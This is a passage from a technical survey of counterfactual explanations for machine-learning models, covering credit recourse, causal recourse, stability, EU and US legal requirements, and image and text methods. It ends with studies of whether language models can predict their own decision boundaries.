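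Other parts of her life also matter. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance shouldn't stay in an old job to improve a credit score. The bank could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. Showing her several counterfactuals lets her choose without revealing anything about herself, but exposes more of the model. Ten independent points on the decision boundary are enough to reconstruct a linear classifier with ten features.

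A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more. An applicant who waits too long would then miss her chance. An auditor can look for such reversals by running the model at small steps from the feature's present value to the suggested one and beyond.

Finally, loans come with different interest rates. A borrower who wants only a low-interest loan learns little from a counterfactual that describes how to qualify for a high-interest one. If nobody sets a rule for choosing the counterfactual's target rate, the bank could choose the rate that earns it the most.

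### When no action would work

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing features that she can act on. For a person x, they look for the action a that solves:

min cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here +1 is the desired output and A(x) is the set of actions open to her, which excludes changes such as becoming younger or giving up a doctorate. For linear classifiers, standard optimisation software either finds the easiest action that gives +1 or, unlike most counterfactual searches, proves that none exists. This took under a tenth of a second in the paper's experiments.

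Some people have no recourse even when the model is simple and accurate. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with enough savings, low debt and no past defaults. Someone who once defaulted can never qualify. Ustun and colleagues show that such a rule can be the most accurate one possible for the data. A linear classifier that uses only features people can change gives everyone recourse, as long as it doesn't put everyone in the same class. The change it requires could still be drastic, such as raising one's income to $1 million.

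They tested several models on records of 30,000 credit card customers, using a penalty that removes features from the model. They rated each action by the largest shift it requires in any feature, in percentiles of the population. Strengthening the penalty hardly affected the error rate, but the median shift required by a person's easiest successful action rose from 20 to 39 percentiles, and some people lost recourse altogether. A developer who compared only error rates would have missed this. Those people lost recourse because of a feature recording whether the customer had ever defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let people recover from an old mistake.

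The proof depends on which actions the developer enters as possible. In another experiment by Ustun and colleagues, one suggested change for a 28-year-old was to have one more payment 60 to 89 days late. That change would produce the desired prediction, but no bank should recommend it. For non-linear models, they suggest fitting a linear approximation near the person's record. This may find useful actions, but it can't prove that none exist.

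### Recourse as intervention

Ustun and colleagues add each action to the person's record as if the other features would stay the same. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that changing a feature in the real world also changes whatever depends on it. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature results from its causes and from other factors specific to the person.

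In their example, a bank adds a customer's salary to five times her savings and requires a total of $225,000. She has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, so her total is $200,000. A search that treats the two features as independent finds that she needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. The effect of a $10,000 raise then takes three steps to compute:

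1. Find her personal amount from her current record: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to 85,000, leaving the savings equation in force.
3. Recompute her savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Her total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which just reaches the threshold. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar directly and $1.50 through savings, so she needs a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000. Karimi and colleagues measure the size of an action by dividing each change by the feature's range. On that measure, the raise is about half the size of saving an extra $5,000, although it leads to a record further from her current one.

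Side effects can also make the advice fail. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and moving there reduces her savings by $6,000. Even with the full $25,000 raise, her total would be 100,000 + 5 × 19,000 = 195,000, less than she started with. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the listed features produces the counterfactual record only if those features don't affect any others.

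They also distinguish features that a person can act on from features that can change. A person can't set her own credit score, but it may rise when her salary or savings do. A search that holds the score fixed because she can't act on it won't account for that rise. The form of the action also matters. If her family gives her $5,000, she can still save part of her salary, so the gift adds to the effect of a raise on her savings instead of replacing it.

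For a 32-year-old man in the German credit data, the ordinary search recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which the causal model predicted would shorten the loan by two months. By the researchers' measure, the causal method's recommendation took 42% less effort. Across 50 people refused credit, actions from the ordinary search took on average 39% more effort than those from the causal method when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

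These reductions in effort are only as reliable as the causal model. Karimi and colleagues drew the diagram of causes themselves and estimated the equations by linear regression. If the diagram is right, their method can never recommend an action that takes more effort than the one found by the ordinary search, so the experiment shows how large the reduction might be but does not test the diagram. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, points out that learning such a model from data requires assuming that no hidden factor affects several features at once, which can be unrealistic.

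For instance, careful people may tend both to earn more and to save more. The 30% figure would then overstate how much a raise increases savings. If the true effect were 10%, the $10,000 raise would bring her total to only $215,000, and she would need a raise of about $16,700. A bank that isn't sure of the figure can quote the larger raise, which works for any effect between 10% and 30% but is two thirds more than the original $10,000.

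Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, used DiCE to generate counterfactuals for simulated data about students, then entered them into the causal equations that had produced the data. On 30 examples, 30% of the counterfactuals conflicted with the result from the equations. The sample is small, and some of the conflicts may come from ordinary prediction errors. The study also tests whether a student would really pass the course, whereas recourse concerns only whether the model would predict a pass. For a borrower, the equivalent question is whether she would repay. An action that gets her approved without making her more able to repay could leave her worse off.

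### Finding errors and contesting decisions

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the causal objection and replied that counterfactuals have uses besides advice, such as finding mistakes in the data. If a clerk typed an applicant's income as $30,000 instead of $50,000, correcting the entry changes nothing else in the record, so it is right to treat the features as independent. Without a counterfactual, the applicant might have to check thousands of entries without knowing which ones mattered. If she learns that her income decided the outcome, she knows to check that entry.

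The counterfactual can also give her grounds to contest the decision, for example because the bank relied on an incomplete record of her earnings. To do this, she needs to know that the decision depended on that record, but she doesn't need to know what would happen if she changed jobs. Wachter and colleagues add that building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be extremely hard.

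This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check and contest decisions, though a single one may point to the wrong entry. If the bank has recorded her debts incorrectly, the nearest counterfactual may still change only her income, where she will find nothing wrong. Several counterfactuals that change different features would give her a better chance of spotting the mistake. The defence doesn't extend to using counterfactuals as advice. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that changing careers to raise income could alter other features and undermine the guidance.

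### Conflicting and unstable counterfactuals

Two counterfactuals can be equally close to a loan applicant and give opposite advice. Suppose a model approves requests of up to $10,000, refuses those between $10,000 and $20,000, and approves those of $20,000 or more, perhaps because past borrowers of large sums offered collateral. Someone who asks for $15,000 is equally far from both limits. The bank could truthfully tell her to ask for less or to ask for more, but either answer alone will give her a misleading idea of the model.

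With the same model, an applicant who requests $14,900 gets a counterfactual of $10,000, while one who requests $15,100 gets a counterfactual of $20,000. The requests differ by $200, but their counterfactuals differ by $10,000. In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) call a method stable if, for any two sufficiently close inputs in the same class, the distance between their counterfactuals is at most k times the distance between the inputs. Here k would have to be at least 50, and for requests of $14,999 and $15,001 it would have to be at least 5,000. No fixed k is enough, so even an exact search is unstable if it returns only one counterfactual.

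Approximate searches also add instability. Methods that start from random points may return different results for the same person, and gradient searches can return very different results after tiny changes to the input. A developer can test for both by repeating the search with new random seeds, then with trivial changes to the record, such as $100 more income, and measuring how much the results change.

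To remedy this, Leofante and Potyka return every counterfactual whose distance is within a tolerance ε of the shortest distance. They prove that one person's nearest counterfactual also appears in the list for anyone in the same class who is less than ε/2 away. With a tolerance of $500, both applicants would see $10,000 and $20,000. But the first would also see every amount from $9,500 to $10,000 and from $20,000 to $20,300, which is far too many. Their practical method therefore discards candidates that are too similar to ones it has already kept. In their experiments, it was more stable and faster than DiCE.

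The extra suggestions in the full list are only slightly further away than the nearest one, by at most ε. However, the applicant has more to read, and the bank reveals more of its model. The instability mainly affects what people infer from the individual statements, and whether two similar customers who compare letters think the bank has treated them fairly. It doesn't make any of the statements false.

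### Points that real data do not support

When Wachter and colleagues measured distance on the raw values of the law school data, some of their counterfactuals gave students a grade average of 8.4 or −1.6. The model returned the target score for these counterfactuals, but no student could act on them.

Less obvious cases are more dangerous. If the bank has never lent to anyone with a certain combination of income, debt and loan amount, the model's approval of that combination is extrapolated from other kinds of customer. The next version of the model may reject it, and a loan officer who sees the unusual application may overrule the approval.

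A developer can check how far each counterfactual is from the nearest real applicant whom the model approved and who repaid, and compare this with the usual distance between neighbouring applicants. Choosing a better-supported counterfactual usually means asking for a larger change, by up to about 31% in the tests by Asael and colleagues. For advice to customers, the larger change is probably justified, because a refused applicant loses more from a suggestion that doesn't work than from one that is somewhat harder than necessary.

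### Models that change before the person acts

The applicant may need a year to follow the bank's advice, and lenders routinely retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues mention recessions and the explanations themselves as reasons for retraining. If a bank tells thousands of people to open savings accounts, many will do so just to get a loan. Having an account may then predict repayment less well, and a retrained model would give it less weight.

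The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to changes in the model because it lies at or just past the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can put it back on the wrong side. Leofante and Potyka cite several studies in which slight changes to a neural network's weights invalidated the counterfactuals produced by many leading methods. A bank can measure this problem by using last year's model to generate counterfactuals for the applications it refused that year, then counting how many of them this year's model would approve.

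One remedy is to recommend a change that goes past the decision boundary. In the example from Karimi and colleagues, if the bank expects its threshold to rise from $225,000 to $230,000, it should tell the customer to seek a raise of $12,000 instead of $10,000. Allowing for an increase of about 2% in the threshold therefore makes the raise she needs 20% larger. Ustun and colleagues suggest a similar margin to protect people who unknowingly change a feature that the bank didn't mention.

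Wachter and colleagues propose two remedies that don't require a larger change. The bank could keep the old model for applicants who received explanations from it, or promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain period. A promise would move the risk from the applicant to the bank, which can estimate it better. The bank would probably want to limit the promise to a few months and exclude applicants whose other circumstances have worsened. Without such a commitment, the letter should say that it describes the decision already made and does not guarantee the next one.

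### Unequal costs between groups

A model can approve similar shares of two groups and still make it much harder for refused people in one group to qualify. Ustun and colleagues showed how this can happen when training data leave people out. They trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 who were under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. Among young adults, the median difficulty of the changes needed to qualify, called the "cost of recourse", was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups. In this case, collecting data on young borrowers would make the required changes smaller.

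Leaving a protected feature out of the model doesn't ensure that recourse is equally difficult for each group. Ustun and colleagues trained a classifier on the German credit data without gender, then compared men and women with the same recorded outcome and similar predicted risk. The difficulty of recourse still differed between them. Two people can have the same score for different reasons, and one may have fallen short on something easier to change.

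An auditor can repeat this comparison for any groups that the data identify. She should report separately how many people in each group have no recourse, because a median over only those with recourse would leave out the people worst affected. Percentiles also don't measure effort. Moving up ten percentiles in income may be much harder for a single parent than for someone without children. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) uses the causal approach to estimate what each person would have to do to reach an outcome, but this requires a causal model that is correct for everyone being compared.

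Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, include the effort recourse takes and access to it among seven dimensions of fair explanation. They also argue that no method that explains a finished model from its outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to detect racial bias. Researchers have also made unfair counterfactuals look fair in an audit. An auditor should therefore generate her own counterfactuals from the model and compare groups' outcomes as well as their explanations.

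### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

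In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that none of this amounted to a binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and its information suggested that her credit standing was very good. The court held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

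The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, in a form she can understand. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to withhold a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. A national law can't impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

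Counterfactuals therefore fit the ruling well as part of an explanation, but one alone would probably not satisfy it, because the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A counterfactual that mentions only income would not show her that the score also depended on her address or age. A bank would do better to list the data it used, explain how each item affected her result, and add a few counterfactuals. An authority with access to the model could then test those statements. This would have been useful in a case where the information the customer received contradicted her actual score.

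### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article can apply even when a loan officer makes the decision, if he relies on a model's score. It does not apply where other EU law already gives her this right.

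A counterfactual could help explain the main elements of the decision. It would not explain the system's role, such as whether the officer could overrule the score or also considered other information, so the bank would have to add that.

The start date for Article 86 is less certain than for the rest of the high-risk rules. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes credit scoring. But the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay may not apply to it.

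On a literal reading, Article 86 would still apply from its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections, so an applicant may find it hard to rely on before December 2027. A bank still shouldn't assume that the right is unavailable to her until then. The GDPR right already applies to fully automated refusals.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

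The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have long required lenders to send a notice with the specific reasons for refusing credit. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, the lender must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out any principal one, though in practice lenders give no more than four. The notice can still be vague. A lender may cite "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or how long it should have been.

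The official commentary on the regulation suggests two ways to find the reasons for a denial. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. Neither method is designed to find the smallest change that would lead to approval, so the reasons may differ from the factors a counterfactual would change.

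In the points system described earlier, an applicant with only a high income (3 points) needs 5 points for approval. Her nearest counterfactual is five years in the same job (2 points), although a clean repayment record is worth 6. Suppose two thirds of those who only just pass have a clean record and nothing else, while the rest have a high income and a long-held job. Together, the two groups average 4 points for repayment and about 0.7 for time in the job. She has no points for either, so under the first method repayment is the main reason for her refusal, yet it isn't part of the counterfactual.

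A counterfactual alone therefore doesn't satisfy the US rules if it omits a principal reason. A list of principal reasons can satisfy them without telling the applicant what to change. A lender that wants to follow the rules and also tell applicants what to change should calculate the reasons and the counterfactuals separately and label them clearly in the letter. It should also check the current text of Regulation B before settling the wording, because this account of the rules dates from 2019.

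## Counterfactuals for text and images, including those language models write about themselves

A loan application consists of a few values that each mean something on their own, so a counterfactual that changes one of them is easy to read. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, however, contains 196,608 numbers, none of which means anything to a viewer on its own. Each word in a document does mean something, but changing one can turn its sentence into nonsense.

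### Why changing pixels or words one by one fails

The usual search for the smallest change that alters the output can also be run on photographs, but it tends to return an adversarial example, with changes too faint to see. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of a photograph's 196,608 numbers, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Shifting every number by 0.004, about one step of brightness, in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 7.9. Turning a single black pixel white increases it by at most 0.03. Both changes are about the same Euclidean distance from the original (1.8 and 1.7), so the search will spread a faint change over the whole picture.

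Words can't change by small amounts, so a program searching for a counterfactual has to try replacing them with other words. A 200-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 6 million single substitutions and 18 trillion double ones. Most of these produce broken sentences, and a classifier's output on them is weak evidence of how it classifies reviews that people write.

As with loan records, a method can learn from real data what is realistic. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) proposes training a generative model on the data and drawing candidate counterfactuals from it. Revise is an early example. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) compares it and other methods with edits made by people. Revise compresses the image into a short code, changes the code, and uses a network trained on real images to turn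 it back into a picture. Each change to the code alters many pixels together. In one test on handwritten digits, Revise found no counterfactual for 22% of the images.

### An image method based on diffusion

Most recent image methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can therefore turn noise into a realistic picture. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, use one that someone else has already trained. Suppose a classifier labels a face as not smiling. To find out what would make it answer "smiling", the method works as follows:

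1. Add noise to the photograph x until it matches step 60 of a 200-step noising process. The noisy image is z = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where ε is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
2. Run the classifier on a clean image, which at the start is the original photograph. Compute how each pixel would have to change to make "smiling" more probable while keeping the picture similar to the original.
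3. Mark the 5% of pixels to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. For most other tasks, the share is 10%.
4. Remove one step of noise, steering the marked pixels in the direction found in step 2. Everywhere else, use the original photograph with the matching amount of noise.
5. Estimate the new clean image by subtracting the noise that the diffusion model predicts. Keep this estimate only at the most sensitive half of the marked pixels, and restore the original pixels elsewhere.
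6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

The clean estimate matters because the classifier learned from clean photographs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) calls other diffusion methods fragile because they need a classifier that works reliably on noisy images.

Guo and colleagues used a set of celebrity faces to test what each part of the method contributes, adding the parts in stages. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower values indicate more realistic images.

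| Version | Classifier's answer changed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean estimate only, weak steering | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| Steering eight times stronger | 100% | 15.94 |
| Strong steering, same marked pixels throughout | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| Strong steering, pixels marked again at each step | 100% | 0.71 |

The last figure overstates how realistic the edits are, because most pixels in each picture are unchanged from the real photograph. When the researchers compared the edited faces with real photographs of other people, the FID was 3.29, against 4.89 for DiME, the older method that theirs extends. Their method also runs over 30 times faster than DiME.

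The method changed the classifier's answer for every street scene in two driving datasets, sometimes by changing the colour of a traffic light. It also edited images of sorrel horses so that the classifier labelled 99.7% of them as zebras, while DiME failed on all of them. But another method, RCSB, produced more realistic zebras, with an FID of 8.0 against 32.5 (lower is better). Guo and colleagues say that the classifier's gradients can be noisy when there are many classes, so the method may mark the wrong pixels. An outside auditor without access to those gradients can't use the method.

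*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise level constant and stops as soon as the classifier is confident enough of the new class. This made it about three times faster than MaskDiME, with similar or better quality.

### A text method that revises its edits

For text, the generator is usually a large language model that rewrites the document. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, call their method iFlip. In their main tests, it explains classifiers built on BERT:

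1. Record the classifier's label for the text and choose a different target label.
2. Ask the language model to edit the text so that it gets the target label.
3. Run the classifier on the edited text. If it gives the target label, stop.
4. Otherwise, send the language model the original, the failed edit and some feedback, and ask for a new version. Repeat for up to five rounds.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that a method such as LIME ranks as most important, or a written critique from the language model. The table shows how often the classifier's label changed when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether a premise sentence supports a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

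| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, premise edited | Inference, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request (FIZLE) | 92% | 42% | 40% | 53% |
| One request listing important words (CGG) | 89% | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| Repeated revision without feedback from the classifier (Causal What-Ifs) | 92% | 64% | 37% | 42% |
| iFlip with written critiques | 99.6% | 90% | 57% | 68% |

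iFlip's edits are larger in some cases. For news topics, the similarity between the original and edited text was 0.53 with iFlip and 0.71 with the plain request, where 1 means the same meaning. iFlip was also not always better at changing the label. With a classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the plain request changed the label for 76% of edited premises and iFlip for at most 73%.

Most of iFlip's advantage seems to come from retrying and stopping at the first success. With the smaller model OLMo2-7B as the generator, a single plain request worked in 40% of cases, averaged over the four tasks, and retrying without feedback worked in 75%. Retrying with a list of important words as feedback worked in 75% to 79%, depending on how the researchers ranked the words, but a list of random words worked in 80%. Giving the classifier's confidence as feedback worked best, at 81%. Stopping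 early matters because later revisions can undo a success. For film reviews with confidence feedback, the success rate fell from 96% to 68% when the revisions continued through every round.

### Does the edit reflect the classifier or the generator?

In both methods, the generator affects what the counterfactual looks like. Suppose the face classifier uses only the mouth. The diffusion model was trained on photographs in which smiling people also have raised cheeks and narrowed eyes, so it may change the cheeks and eyes along with the mouth, and a viewer may conclude that the classifier uses the eyes. If the classifier instead relies on a faint pattern that the generator never draws, no counterfactual will reveal it.

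*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which are consistent with the data, from faithful ones, which are consistent with what the classifier has learned about the data. A faithful counterfactual may have to look strange if the classifier has learned something strange. To estimate faithfulness, the paper generates inputs from the classifier itself, by following its gradients with some random noise added, and checks whether the counterfactual resembles them.

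Better generators don't necessarily solve this problem. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time series, warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness of explanations while making the measure less meaningful. Its own generator's uncertainty estimates were least accurate on the kinds of data where the explanations scored best.

Some methods add a third model. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) steer the search with a second classifier that resists adversarial changes, so that the edits don't become meaningless noise. This makes the pictures clearer, but they may also reflect what the second classifier has learned about each class.

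iFlip's results on film reviews suggest that the generator did most of the work there. On average, the edits needed between 0.01 and 0.13 rounds of revision, depending on the language model, so the first draft nearly always succeeded before the classifier had given any feedback. Edits written for the BERT classifier also changed the RoBERTa classifier's label in about 90% to 95% of cases. A language model that knows how to turn a bad review into a good one can do this without any information about either classifier. The two classifiers may really rely on the same words, but the edits can't show how they differ.

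Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to separate changes that tend to occur together. In their example, a classifier for blond hair was trained on photographs in which people with blond hair are often female and wearing make-up. An ordinary method may change all three features at once. Their method changes one learned component of the image at a time, generates the resulting image and runs the actual classifier on it. They then rank the components by how often changing each one alters the classifier's answer.

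The method found that a classifier separating freight cars from passenger cars used a shortcut based on railway tracks, with 40 confirmed changes of label. The before-and-after pictures showed that the component automatically named "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track. Retraining the classifier to ignore this component raised its accuracy, averaged over cars with and without such a view, from 96.4% to 97.2%. The method can find only shortcuts that its list of components includes.

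A developer can run two checks on any generated counterfactual. The first is to undo the edit piece by piece, as DiCE does with loan records. If restoring the original eyes in an edited image doesn't change the classifier's answer, the edit to the eyes was unnecessary. The second is to repeat the procedure with a different classifier, ideally one trained to use another cue. If the counterfactuals look the same for both, they reflect what the generator learned about the class rather than the cues the classifiers use.

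### When a language model explains itself

A language model can be both the classifier and the generator. After it answers a question, a user can ask how the input would have to change for it to answer differently. This is convenient and removes the mismatch between two models, but the explanation is true only if the model can predict its own answer to an input that it hasn't yet processed. The test has three steps:

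1. Predict: give the model the input and record its answer.
2. Edit: ask it to revise the input so that its answer would be different.
3. Test: give it the revised input in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes.

The new conversation is necessary because the earlier answer and the request to change it could influence the result.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease. If a doctor asks what would change this rating, the model might answer that it would have predicted low risk at 110. That answer misleads the doctor if the model still predicts high risk at 110 in a new conversation. If the model would already have predicted low risk at 134, the answer is true but doesn't show how close the patient was to a low-risk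 rating.

To detect both problems, the researchers needed to know the nearest input that would change each answer. They built three datasets small enough to cover every possible combination of values, and recorded each model's answer to all of them:

- Income: 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. Does this person earn more than $50,000?
- House prices: floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, or 1,600 houses. Is the price above $1.5 million?
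- Heart disease: age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, or 1,936 patients. Does this patient have the disease?

It doesn't matter whether the answers are correct, because the test compares each model only with itself.

They measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its range and averaging over the features. Adding 500 square feet to a house gives a distance of 0.013, and adding a bedroom gives 0.063. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original minus that of the nearest valid counterfactual. A value of 0 means no valid counterfactual is closer, and 1 is the full width of the dataset.

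The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each received two kinds of request: one for a revision that would change its answer, and one for the smallest such revision, with an explanation of the distance measure. The table gives averages over all seven.

| Dataset | Request | Valid | Excess distance, if valid | Exactly the nearest |
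|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any revision | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest revision | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any revision | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest revision | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any revision | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest revision | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Across the three datasets, the models found the nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases when not asked for a small change and in 14.9% when asked for one. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

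Without that request, the models usually made changes so large that the changes were almost certain to succeed. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The user learns from such an answer only that the largest house is expensive.

When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter their predictions. The highest validity was Claude Sonnet 3.7's 67% on income, but its validity on house prices was only 18%, where o3 was best at 40%. About half of the valid answers were exactly the nearest counterfactual, probably more through luck than self-knowledge, since a tiny edit works whenever the original lies beside the decision boundary.

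The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the requests in 20 ways, used three other distance measures or made the models' outputs more random. They ran the first two checks only on Llama 3.3 70B.

### Why the models failed

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was that the models have no stable decision boundary. They worded the income question in 50 ways, and Llama 3.3 70B's answers changed only in a narrow band near the boundary. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings.

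Another possible explanation was that the models can't work out the distances. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the reasoning models (o3 and the two versions of DeepSeek-R1) were right 98% to 100% of the time and the others 58% to 72%. Guessing would give 25%. Poor arithmetic may hold back the weaker group, but it can't explain why o3 failed.

The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek-R1 model wrote before answering. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly but never predicted its own answer for the revised house. It reasoned instead about house prices in general, or about the boundary of some other model.

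Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan. For each of at least five candidate revisions, it had to imagine seeing the revised house in a new conversation, predict its own answer and adjust the revision accordingly. The model followed the plan, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions of its own answers were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation. They leave open whether different training could teach this.

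### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more favourable result with ten models from two families. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. They then edited the text and classified the edited version separately. The table shows how often the answer changed with the plainest of three prompts, and gives model sizes in billions of parameters.

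| Model | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all the prompts, each doubling in model size went with an average rise of about 12 percentage points, but the gains levelled off among the larger models. The largest Qwen model did little better than one less than half its size. On film reviews, Llama gained 36 points between 3B and 8B but only about 3 points between 8B and 70B.

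The researchers also compared the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Bigger models made a larger share of their changes within those passages. One of the three prompts asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. This prompt produced the edits closest to the human evidence in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the smallest edits also in 15 of 20.

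Kalyvas and colleagues say that this prompt lowered faithfulness, but their figures are mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, the share of changed answers rose in 11 combinations and fell in 9. It fell in all six results for Qwen models of 14B and above, by as much as 11 points. For those models, the edits looked more like human reasoning but were less likely to change the answer, so a reader who judged them by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful explanations.

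### How the two results fit together

Model size can't explain why the two studies' results differ so much. When asked for the smallest change, Llama 3.3 70B produced valid counterfactuals in 10% to 25% of cases on Mayne and colleagues' tables. In the other study, the closely related Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in 82% and 87% of cases.

The tasks are a more likely reason. A model that replaces "dull" with "gripping" can rely on the words' ordinary meanings. But language doesn't indicate the age at which a particular model starts to predict an income above $50,000, so the model needs information about itself to find that age. In their plain prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues ask for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, without telling the model that this means its own answer.

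The two groups also measured edits differently. Kalyvas and colleagues checked that the edited text stayed close to the original, but they couldn't check that it was the closest text that would change the answer, because nobody can list every possible text. In an example from their prompts, the model changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That edit changes the answer, but one or two of the changes might have been enough. Mayne and colleagues would have counted any unnecessary part as excess distance.

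The effect of size comes largely from models much smaller than those Mayne and colleagues tested. A model with one billion parameters may fail to write a coherent positive review. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between general ability and success among their seven larger models.

Testing each model's edits on the other models could separate self-knowledge from general writing skill. If the edits change the other models' answers as often as the model's own, their success is not evidence of self-knowledge about its decision boundary. The test should include recent models, since the newest in these two studies date from April 2025.

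A program can get a reliable counterfactual from a language model without depending on the model's self-knowledge. It can ask for any revision, confirm in a new conversation that the revision changes the answer, and then undo it piece by piece, checking each change in another new conversation. For o3's 10,000-square-foot house, this would soon show which of the additions were unnecessary. Every step relies on an answer the model actually gave, though the result may not be the nearest counterfactual.

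## Testing whether examples help people understand a model

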